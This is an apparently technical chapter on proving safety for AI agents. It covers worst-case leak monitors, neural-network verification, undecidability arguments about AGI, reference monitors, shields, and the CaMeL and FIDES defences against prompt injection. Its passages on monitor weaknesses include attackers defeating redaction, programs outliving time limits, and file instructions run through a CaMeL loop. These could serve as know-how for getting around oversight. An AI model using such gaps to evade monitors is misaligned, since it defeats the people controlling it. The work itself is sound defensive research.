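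Correlation matters more as controls improve. For two controls with the same miss rate $p$ and correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two controls each have a miss rate of 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 4.6% of the time, which is 4.6 times the 1% expected if they were independent. With the same correlation and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, both miss about 1 time in 2,500, which is 400 times the independent figure of 1 in a million.

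### A bound that allows for any dependence

Solko-Breslin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, apply the Fréchet approach to a whole run. Their monitor checks each tool call before it executes. It calculates the highest possible probability that the call would break a policy, given everything the agent has done so far, and blocks the call if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The calculation starts with uncertain facts, such as "this file is confidential" or "the redaction tool fails". A security engineer sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each. For a tool, the upper limit on the probability of failure can be a Clopper-Pearson limit from tests with known answers. For a file, the limits can come from a classifier that looks for personal or confidential information.

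Fixed rules then carry confidentiality from file to file:

| Action | Is the resulting file confidential? |
|---|---|
| Copy a file | If the original is |
| Combine two files | If either one is |
| Redact a file | If the original is and redaction fails |
| Create a file known to be clean | No |
| Create a file known to be confidential | Yes |

In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, copies the combined file and sends the copy to an outside supplier. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B is confidential with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The rules reduce the four commands to one condition:

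$$\text{leak} = (A \text{ confidential and redaction fails}) \text{ or } (B \text{ confidential}).$$

If the three facts are independent, the first part has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the leak probability is

$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 27.2\%.$$

But the three probabilities do not determine how the facts go together. There are eight combinations of true and false, and an unknown distribution $\mu$ gives each combination $x$ a probability. The worst case is the solution of a *linear program*, which here means choosing $\mu$ to make the leak as likely as possible without contradicting the limits:

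$$R^* = \max_{\mu} \sum_{x \text{ with a leak}} \mu(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_f \le \sum_{x \text{ with } f \text{ true}} \mu(x) \le u_f \ \text{ for every fact } f.$$

The probabilities $\mu(x)$ must also be non-negative and add up to 1. In the example, $\ell_f$ and $u_f$ are equal because the monitor has exact probabilities. One distribution that gives the maximum is:

| Share of cases | A confidential | Redaction fails | B confidential | Leak |
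|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10% | No | No | No | No |

The shares match all three probabilities, and the leak probability is 30.0%. Redaction fails only when A is confidential, which makes the first part of the condition as likely as possible. It never fails when B is confidential, so the two ways a leak can happen never occur together. If the monitor blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more, it blocks this e-mail, but a monitor that assumed independence would let it through.

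### Making the calculation fast enough

Each additional fact doubles the number of true/false combinations. With 30 facts there are about a billion, too many to check before every tool call. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that both facts in each pair are true, which comes to 465 probabilities for 30 facts.

These numbers form a matrix $M$, in which $M_{0u}$ is the probability that $u$ is true and $M_{uw}$ is the probability that $u$ and $w$ are both true. Any longer rule can be broken into steps with at most two inputs, and each step becomes a linear equation. If $v$ means "$u$ and $w$", then $M_{0v} = M_{uw}$. If $v$ means "$u$ or $w$", then

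$$M_{0v} = M_{0u} + M_{0w} - M_{uw}.$$

The matrix must also be *positive semidefinite*, which is true for any probability distribution because the average of a squared quantity cannot be negative. Maximising the leak probability under these constraints is a *semidefinite program*, which can be solved efficiently. The engineer can add constraints for pairs of facts known to be independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated.

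The soundness theorem states that the result is never below the exact worst case:

$$R^* \le R^*_{\text{SDP}}.$$

Every distribution allowed in the exact problem produces a matrix that meets the new constraints and has the same leak probability. The semidefinite program may also allow matrices that correspond to no real distribution, which can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. Therefore, if $R^*_{\text{SDP}}$ is below the monitor's threshold, $R^*$ must be too.

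### Results and blocked work

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on agent runs from two benchmarks, Intercode (command-line tasks) and ATBench (a wider range of tool use). They generated the failure probabilities at random and kept only runs small enough for the exact calculation. A run counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%. The ranges below cover the three thresholds.

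| Method | Unsafe runs blocked, Intercode | Unsafe runs blocked, ATBench | Share of blocks that were correct, both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| Sampling with independence | 60.0–70.2% | 78.7–91.9% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no cut-off for each fact | 70.2–93.9% | 83.5–96.5% | 94.9–100% |

The semidefinite program took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench. On a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software, it took 1.9 seconds, longer than an earlier method that also allows for dependence took.

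The independence assumption does not explain all of the gap in the second row, because that method also drew each probability at random from the permitted range instead of using the upper limit. In another Intercode test where it used the upper limits, it blocked 83.0% to 95.8% of unsafe runs. Assuming independence could also make the monitor too strict. When the input files were positively correlated and redaction failures were independent, only 60.6% of its blocks were correct at the 20% threshold, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program.

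The last column of the table is a poor measure of how much legitimate work the monitor would stop, because it compares each block with the worst-case risk, not with whether confidential data actually leaked. In the four-command example, the real leak probability could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. A monitor with a 25% threshold would always block the e-mail, and the benchmark would count the block as correct even if the real probability were 20%. In these results, the faster calculation adds few unnecessary blocks to those made by the exact one, but the worst-case approach itself may still block a lot of harmless work.

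This drawback grows with the length of a run. Suppose the office agent combines ten files, each with a 10% chance of being confidential. The chance that the result is confidential is 10% if a shared cause makes either all ten files or none of them confidential, 65% if the files are independent, and 100% in the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% in long runs that combine many uncertain files, even when each initial probability is small. The monitor could ask a person to approve these cases, but frequent prompts would make the agent less useful and lead the person to check each request less carefully.

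Adding more redaction tools does not necessarily lower the bound. If the agent uses several different tools on the same file, and each fails at most 0.1% of the time, the worst-case rate at which they all fail together is still 0.1%. Supporting the claim that the office agent leaks at most once in a million runs would require a tool with a much lower failure bound, strong evidence about how the tools' failures are related, or a limit on how often confidential files reach this point.

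### What the bound assumes

The semidefinite program protects against unknown dependence between facts, but its inputs still have to be correct. A failure limit from a test set applies only if the agent's files resemble the test files. If ten tools each have a limit set at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 50%. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the developer can use 99.5% confidence for each tool. A test of $n$ files with no failures then gives a limit of about $5.3/n$ instead of $3/n$.

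The rules must correctly describe what each tool does. Copying a file is simple to describe, but some commands run other commands, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model these by hand. Agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. If a rule treats a script's output as clean when it contains a confidential paragraph, the calculated risk will be too low. The monitor must also check every tool call before it executes, with no way for the agent or an attacker to bypass it.

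Finally, the method assumes that attackers cannot influence when the tools fail. They may send the agent hostile instructions and may know the tools, the policy and the failure rates, but they must not be able to make a failure more likely. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this assumption could be justified if the tools receive only inputs from trusted sources, or if they are robust to the changes an attacker can make. They leave it to others to check whether either condition holds.

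This assumption is the hardest to defend for the office agent. A developer can retest a tool, review a rule or prove that a fixed program checks every call, but cannot sample the attacks that someone will invent after seeing the system. The agent reads mail from outsiders, who could plant an instruction to spell out account numbers in words before redacting a file. If the tool recognises only digits, its failure rate on these files is 100%, compared with 10% on the test set. Yang notes that adaptive attacks have defeated published defences against hostile instructions, though Yang's own test included no attacker who adapted to the controls.

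Considering every possible dependence does not solve this problem, because the calculation still assumes that the 10% limit holds. In the four-command example, if an attacker can make redaction fail every time, the worst-case leak probability rises from 30% to 100%. The developer can keep the bound valid by setting the failure limit to 1 for any tool whose input an attacker can influence. The redaction tool then no longer lowers the bound, so the monitor would have to block the e-mail or ask a person to approve it.

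## What can be proved about the learned model itself

A test of the redaction tool covers only the inputs that testers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated region, including any that an attacker might choose there. *Neural-network verification* is the search for such proofs about learned models. It now works well for small networks that make a single decision. A language model that takes 200 actions in a row is much harder to verify, and some researchers argue that verifying a sufficiently general AI system is impossible in principle.

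### A proof about one small unit

A neural network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. A verification problem gives a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and asks whether

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every picture that differs from a particular photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel. $Y$ would then contain the outputs in which "stop sign" has the highest score.

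Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of weighted sums and *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. A very small network with one such unit is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Suppose $y$ must stay between −0.1 and 1. Its true range is 0 to 0.5, so it does, but a verifier has to prove this without trying every $x$.

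The simplest method is interval arithmetic. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and $x/2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so $y$ lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This range is correct but too wide to prove either limit. To reach 1.5, $x$ would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not record that both terms depend on the same $x$.

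Linear bounds keep the connection. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line $(x+1)/2$ and never below 0. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = 0.5, \qquad y \ge 0 - \frac{x}{2} \ge -0.5.$$

This proves the upper limit but not the lower one. An exact search finishes the job by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x$ is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and $y = -x/2$. Otherwise ReLU(x) is $x$ and $y = x/2$. In both cases $y$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so the requirement holds. (A better line would also have worked. ReLU(x) is never below $x/2$, which gives $y \ge 0$ at once, and the best current tools search for such lines automatically.)

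A unit needs splitting only if its input can take either sign within the region. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls the other units *stable*. With $n$ unstable units there can be $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Verifiers therefore use *branch and bound*, which calculates bounds, splits a unit only where the bounds are too loose, and drops every case the bounds already settle. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that adds linear constraints for each case, which also tightens the bounds on the rest of the network. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

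### The aircraft networks

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact method that delays splitting units as long as possible. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs describing the aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

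Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponentially long searches in the worst case. The proof encodes a logic puzzle, finding true-or-false values that make a formula true, as a network. Each variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and one output shows whether the formula is true. Another output adds up a penalty for each input, $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network can output "true" with no penalty exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

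The worst case is a poor guide to typical problems, however. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. The competition also included 100 logic puzzles in network form, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

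### What the best tools can verify

The overall winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by a proof or by a counterexample. Its results on five groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Permitted changes to the input | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
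| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around rephrasings of a sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | All pixels, slightly | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | All pixels, by 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The large image classifier has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems exclude those that a basic method could prove. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are also harder to bound because their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products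 poorly. The tested transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties. This result is doubtful because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems in the competition, and the transformer set contains so few properties known to be false that it would rarely expose a faulty verifier. A method is *sound* if it never certifies something false, but a program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

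Many verifiers also model the network using exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. A proof that an output stays just below a limit may therefore not hold for the program in use.

### Language models so far

Proofs about language models are still limited to small parts of small models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind current agents. Ladner and Althoff compared parts of GPT-2 with *replacement networks*, simpler networks that each imitate one part of a model and have readable labels on their active units. For each sentence, they built a region containing the internal values that result from replacing words with synonyms, then proved a limit on how far the replacement's output could differ from the original part's output within that region.

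The verifiers did not scale to the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer instead of carrying one region through from the input. Their bounds on separate layers therefore do not combine into a proof about what GPT-2 writes. It would often be impossible anyway to prove that replacing a single word with a synonym leaves GPT-2's next-token prediction unchanged, because the prediction changed in 21% of cases.

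*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a different method to reach a similar depth, certifying the behaviour of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 and in the second layer of a larger version. Neither study proves anything about a complete answer or a multi-step run.

### Why many steps make it harder

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns a network's output for one set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, in which the network controls something over time. In a closed loop, each output changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies the next input. If $R_t$ is a set that contains every state possible after $t$ steps, and $F(s, a)$ is the state that follows when the network takes action $a$ in state $s$, the verifier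 needs

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{F(s, f(s)) : s \in R_t\}.$$

Any overestimate in $R_t$ carries over into $R_{t+1}$, where the verifier adds a new one.

Suppose a controller measures how far a room is from its target temperature and corrects a tenth of the difference at each step. A room that starts within 1 degree of the target is within 0.9 degrees after one step and within about 0.005 degrees after 50. Interval arithmetic bounds the difference and the correction separately. The difference lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.1 and 0.1, so their sum lies between −1.1 and 1.1. The calculated range grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, reaching about ±117 degrees after 50 steps and ±190 million degrees after 200, the length of the office agent's runs.

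A *zonotope* avoids this particular mistake by recording where uncertainty comes from. In the form given by *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), each quantity is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns:

$$z_i = a_i + \sum_j b_{ij}\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \in [l_j, u_j].$$

For the room, the difference is $\epsilon$ and the correction is $-0.1\epsilon$, so the next difference is exactly $0.9\epsilon$. But an unstable ReLU usually adds a new unknown. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that tools limit the number of unknowns to stay fast, and that removing one makes the set less precise. So if a network has many unstable units, the overestimate still grows over a long run.

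Wider regions are also harder to verify. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), a network for a power grid passed verification at 54.5% of the grid's nodes when inputs could vary by 0.02 on a normalised scale, at 2.2% with a variation of 0.05, and at none with 0.1. Verification took 5.1 seconds at a variation of 0.01 and 72.7 seconds at 0.1. A region that grew by a factor of 1.1 a step would widen from 0.02 to about 0.05 in ten steps.

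An *invariant* is a property that, once true, remains true after every step, so a proof about one step covers runs of any length. In the room example, if the difference is at most 1 degree now, it is at most 0.9 degrees after the next step, so it can never exceed 1 degree. VNN-COMP included 12 such problems for control systems with two to six state variables, where the verifier had to show that a learned set of safe states contained no forbidden state and that no step led out of it. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

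Another group of 80 problems concerned the stability of a small simulated drone. Two tools settled all of them, but the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to that approximation, and to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

### Agents that write text

For the office agent, $R_t$ would have to contain every possible state of its files, its mailboxes and the conversation so far. These states form a much larger and less regular space than the six numbers that describe a drone.

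The agent also chooses its words partly at random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. Nearly every token usually has some small probability, so the model could produce almost any text. A useful proof would therefore have to limit probabilities rather than track which texts are possible. For the office agent's claim of at most 1 leak in a million runs, it could show that the chance of a leaking action is at most 5 in a billion in every situation the agent might reach, which is the per-step cap that testing could not provide.

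Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness, but a small change in the input may still change which token is most likely, and that token becomes part of every later input. If two tokens remain possible at each of 50 positions, there are about $10^{15}$ possible texts to account for.

Text has no natural equivalent of "every pixel within 1%". An attacker can write any e-mail, and there are $10^{2000}$ possible messages of 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols. Researchers therefore prove results about slight rewordings of a given text, but attackers are not limited to slight rewordings.

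Even those regions do not match real text closely. For the sentence classifiers in the table above, the designers generated rephrasings of a sentence, used a separate model to convert each into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contained a point that the classifier got wrong. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, in which case the failure does not matter. A rephrasing that the designers did not generate may also lie outside a box that passed, where the proof does not cover it.

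Finally, harm is hard to express as a condition on tokens. An ACAS Xu property compares five scores, but the office agent's condition depends on where a file's content came from and who receives it. The same command, "send report.pdf to this address", can therefore satisfy or violate the condition, and a proof about the model's output is not enough to establish that the condition holds.

### Rice's theorem

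All of these obstacles concern specification or the amount of computation needed. Some researchers make a stronger argument from computability theory, which studies what algorithms can do with unlimited time.

A property of a program is *semantic* if it depends only on the output the program gives for each input, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem (1953) is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

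Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever outputs a confidential file. Given any program $P$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ on $w$, discards the result, and then outputs a confidential file. The new program leaks exactly when $P$ finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes on any input. This is the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it, so no such checker can exist.

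The theorem assumes a single checker that answers yes or no for every program. It does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and it does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. For example, we can verify that a program with no output command never outputs a confidential file.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to one pass through a fixed neural network, which always ends after a known number of operations. That is why an exact search can settle any ReLU problem, given enough time. The office agent's runs are also finite if its developer limits them to 200 actions and limits the length of every message and file. All the possible runs could in principle be checked one by one, but this would take far too long.

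### Arguments about general AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends this reasoning to AGI, taken to be a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit. For a fixed system with unlimited inputs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that every consistent formal system able to express arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove.

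Real computers are finite, so checking only finite machines could avoid these results. Melo and colleagues (2025), as Gumbau Mezquita describes their position, propose building AGI from finite configurations that are certain to halt, which someone could in principle check exhaustively. Guaranteed halting is not enough, because an agent can leak a file and then halt, and because even programs that always halt can have properties that no algorithm decides if their inputs are unlimited. The proposal works in theory because the inputs and memory are finite too, but with $10^{2000}$ possible e-mails, an exhaustive check would be of little practical help.

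Gumbau Mezquita's objection to Melo and colleagues uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. For any program, one can write a logical sentence that describes a finished run on a finite grid of time steps and memory cells. The sentence is true of some finite grid exactly when the program halts. If a method could confirm every such sentence that is false on all finite grids, it could also recognise every program that runs forever, and no method can do that.

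This result concerns one certificate that covers finite machines of every size. An organisation needs a certificate for the machines it uses. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, although the computation can be intractable in the worst case.

The second half of the paper concerns self-modification. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that safety certificates can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Rice's theorem does not support this as a claim about each individual system. For example, an agent might rewrite its planning code every night but be able to send mail only through a fixed filter that it cannot alter. A proof about the filter would remain valid even as the agent's behaviour changed. The paper counts such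 measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. An organisation that wants its office agent to keep files confidential may be willing to make them.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The result depends on their definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
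- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system $A$ checks whether programs always finish. Consider a program that runs $A$ on its own code, loops forever if $A$ answers that the program always finishes, and stops if $A$ gives any other answer. A safe $A$ cannot answer that the program always finishes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore always finishes, and anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can prove it. A human can thus solve a problem that $A$ never can, so $A$ is not an AGI.

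The proof needs all three definitions in their strict form. A single puzzle that a system cannot solve disqualifies it from being an AGI, however capable it is otherwise. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions might still be compatible and useful, though they prove a similar result for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of certain answers. Neither result implies that a safe system must be unverifiable. The argument assumes that $A$ is safe, and an office agent could decline to answer the puzzle and still never leak a file.

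None of these arguments rules out verifying a particular system over a finite horizon, or building a system to be easy to verify.

### Building systems for proof

In reply to the undecidability arguments, supporters of provably safe AI say that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. They can choose a design whose safety they know how to prove, and reject any design whose proof fails. An AI system could even write the proof, as long as a small, trusted program checks it. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, because a checker that rejects some safe designs can still be sound.

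Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks may be less capable. VNN-COMP reports the *certified accuracy* of a set of image classifiers trained this way, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network's figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly. Across six networks trained to be easier to verify, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

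Ladner and Althoff found that training a replacement network with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. This made the replacement a more faithful copy of the model, but it did not make the model safer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model itself. It replaces a small mechanism for handling quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, with a short symbolic program and verifies the result over 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. The result shows that developers can build a provable part into a language model, but handling quotation marks in 1,280 prompts is a much simpler task than deciding which files to send.

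Designing models for proof therefore removes the objection in principle, but it has not yet produced a capable language model that anyone can verify. Developers can apply the same idea to the ordinary software around the model, where proofs are much easier, and assume that the model might request any action.

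## What can be proved about the software that carries out the actions

A language model produces text that requests an action, such as sending an e-mail, and ordinary software in the harness carries out the request. A developer can therefore prove that the software blocks every request that would break a stated condition, without proving anything about which requests the model will make.

### The reference monitor

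A *reference monitor* is software that every action must pass through and that allows or blocks each one by a fixed policy. The idea comes from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force on protecting shared computers. Anderson required that the monitor check every access, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues, who extended such monitors to uncertain labels, describe how the ordinary kind works for an agent. The monitor keeps a record $s$ of everything the policy depends on, such as the labels on files. A function $\Delta$ gives the new record after a tool call, and a policy $\Pi$ marks each record as acceptable or not. When the model requests a call $t$, the monitor goes through a cycle:

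1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It calculates what the record would be afterwards, $s' = \Delta(s, t)$, and checks $\Pi(s')$.
3. If $s'$ is acceptable, the tool runs and the monitor commits $s'$ as the new record. Otherwise it discards $s'$, keeps $s$ and tells the agent why it blocked the call.

### Why the horizon stops mattering

Let $I$ be a condition on the record, and suppose that two things are true. $I$ holds at the start, and no call that the monitor allows can break it:

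$$I(s_0), \qquad I(s) \ \text{and} \ \Pi(\Delta(s,t)) = \text{Allow} \ \Rightarrow \ I(\Delta(s,t)) \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

Then $I$ holds after any number of steps. The proof is by induction. $I$ holds at step 0. Suppose it holds after $k$ steps and the model requests a call. If the monitor blocks the call, the record does not change, so $I$ still holds. If the monitor allows it, $I$ holds in the new record by the condition on the right. In both cases $I$ holds after $k+1$ steps. $I$ is therefore an invariant, like the temperature limit in the room example.

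This argument holds however the model chose the call, even if the choice was random, mistaken or under an attacker's control. In the union bound, the cap on each step's risk is zero after every history, so the caps add up to zero for 200 actions or two million, as long as the premises hold.

For the office agent, the obvious invariant is "no file labelled confidential is sent outside". Because the label has to follow copied content, the developer needs a second invariant, that everything containing confidential content carries the label. These rules preserve both:

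| Requested action | Monitor's rule |
|---|---|
| Open a confidential file | Allow, and label the agent's whole conversation confidential |
| Write to a file | Allow, and add the conversation's label to the file |
| Copy or merge files | Allow, and label the result confidential if any source is |
| Remove a label | Block |
| Send or share outside | Block if the content or the conversation is confidential |

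The proof checks one row at a time. It covers the earlier leak through a project folder, because the label travels with the copy.

The record can also change without the agent acting. A colleague might remove a label by mistake, or set an internal address to forward to a supplier after the monitor has classed it as internal. The proof then needs the same condition for other people's actions, or the monitor must check the current labels and forwarding rules immediately before it sends each message and prevent changes to them until it has finished sending.

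### Caps on consequences

Invariants can also limit the damage from actions that the monitor allows. To keep total spending within a budget $B$, the monitor adds up past payments and allows a new one of amount $a$ only if

$$\text{total} + a \le B.$$

The total can then never exceed $B$, however badly the agent chooses its purchases. This bound on severity requires no estimate of how often the agent errs.

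A limit must cover the whole period of the claim. A limit of 100 dollars per run allows a million dollars a month over 10,000 runs, so a monthly limit needs one total that all runs share. The monitor must check and update that total in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous runs could both pass the check when 950 of 1,000 dollars has been spent, each spend 40, and bring the total to 1,030.

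A cap on volume works the same way. If the office agent can send at most 20 external e-mails a day, each with one recipient and one file, at most 620 files can leave in a 31-day month, even if every label is wrong. The developer would also have to cap file size, since one archive can contain thousands of documents.

Checking each request is not enough to enforce a time limit. A monitor can block every new call after an hour, but a program that the agent started in the 59th minute may keep running. Enforcing the limit also requires a timer outside the agent's control that ends running programs and cancels scheduled jobs.

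### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. All of them are *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. According to a summary by Basin and colleagues (2012), the mechanism must be able to judge compliance from the sequence of actions alone, and a run that violates the policy at any point cannot become acceptable later. Examples include "no labelled file goes outside" and "spending stays below the budget".

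A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Until the agent finishes, it might still do so, and a monitor that stops it early only guarantees that it never will. Adding a deadline makes a violation visible after a finite time, but a monitor cannot keep the deadline from passing. It could take the missing action itself, for instance by escalating the ticket an hour before the deadline. This goes beyond Schneider's kind of enforcement and works only if somebody receives the escalation.

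Such a monitor also cannot enforce secrecy in the strict sense, because secrecy concerns more than one run. Suppose the agent invites a supplier to lunch if a confidential bid is above a million dollars and sends nothing if it is below. The agent sends no confidential words in either run, yet a supplier who knows the pattern learns about the bid. The leak can be seen only by comparing the two runs. A monitor can prevent it by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on all outside mail once the agent has opened a confidential file, but that rule also blocks many harmless messages.

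### Shields

The rules for the office agent work because blocking an e-mail is always safe. But some systems can reach a state in which every option, including doing nothing, leads to harm. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed *shields* to keep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, out of such states.

For example, a tank might have a capacity of 100 litres and a valve that, once opened, stays open for three steps and adds 10 litres at each. A monitor that looks one step ahead would let the learner open the valve at 85 litres, since the tank would then contain 95. The tank would overflow at the next step because the valve could not yet be closed. The shield has to stop the learner from opening the valve whenever the tank contains more than 70 litres.

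To build a shield, the designer computes the largest set $W$ of acceptable states in which at least one action is certain to keep the system in $W$. The shield allows only such actions. By the same induction, the system never leaves $W$, whatever the learner has learned. The computation needs a description of what each action can do to the surroundings, and the proof holds only if that description includes everything that can happen.

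### CaMeL and FIDES

The office agent's rules are safe but very restrictive. After the agent opens one confidential file, it cannot write to anyone outside for the rest of the run. *Prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads, creates a similar problem. If the agent has read an outsider's e-mail, a strict monitor should treat everything the agent does next as untrusted. Two designs from 2025 reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

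CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted data but cannot use tools. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of sending Bob a message when his address is in a chat channel. The planning model writes three instructions: read the channel, have the other model extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. A separate program, the interpreter, carries them out. Text planted in the channel can corrupt the extracted address, but it cannot add instructions to the plan.

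That prevents attackers from changing the plan, but not from changing the data in it. So the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a policy before each tool call. A policy could block any message to an address taken from an untrusted source.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the plan is protected only if the model that reads untrusted data does not control which actions run. Some tasks break this condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a user asking a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever tool call the file requested. With policy checks off, an attack using such a file succeeded in two trials.

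*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model choose one action at a time. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted. Combined data takes the stricter label. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

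When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. Before a tool call, FIDES can check two policies:

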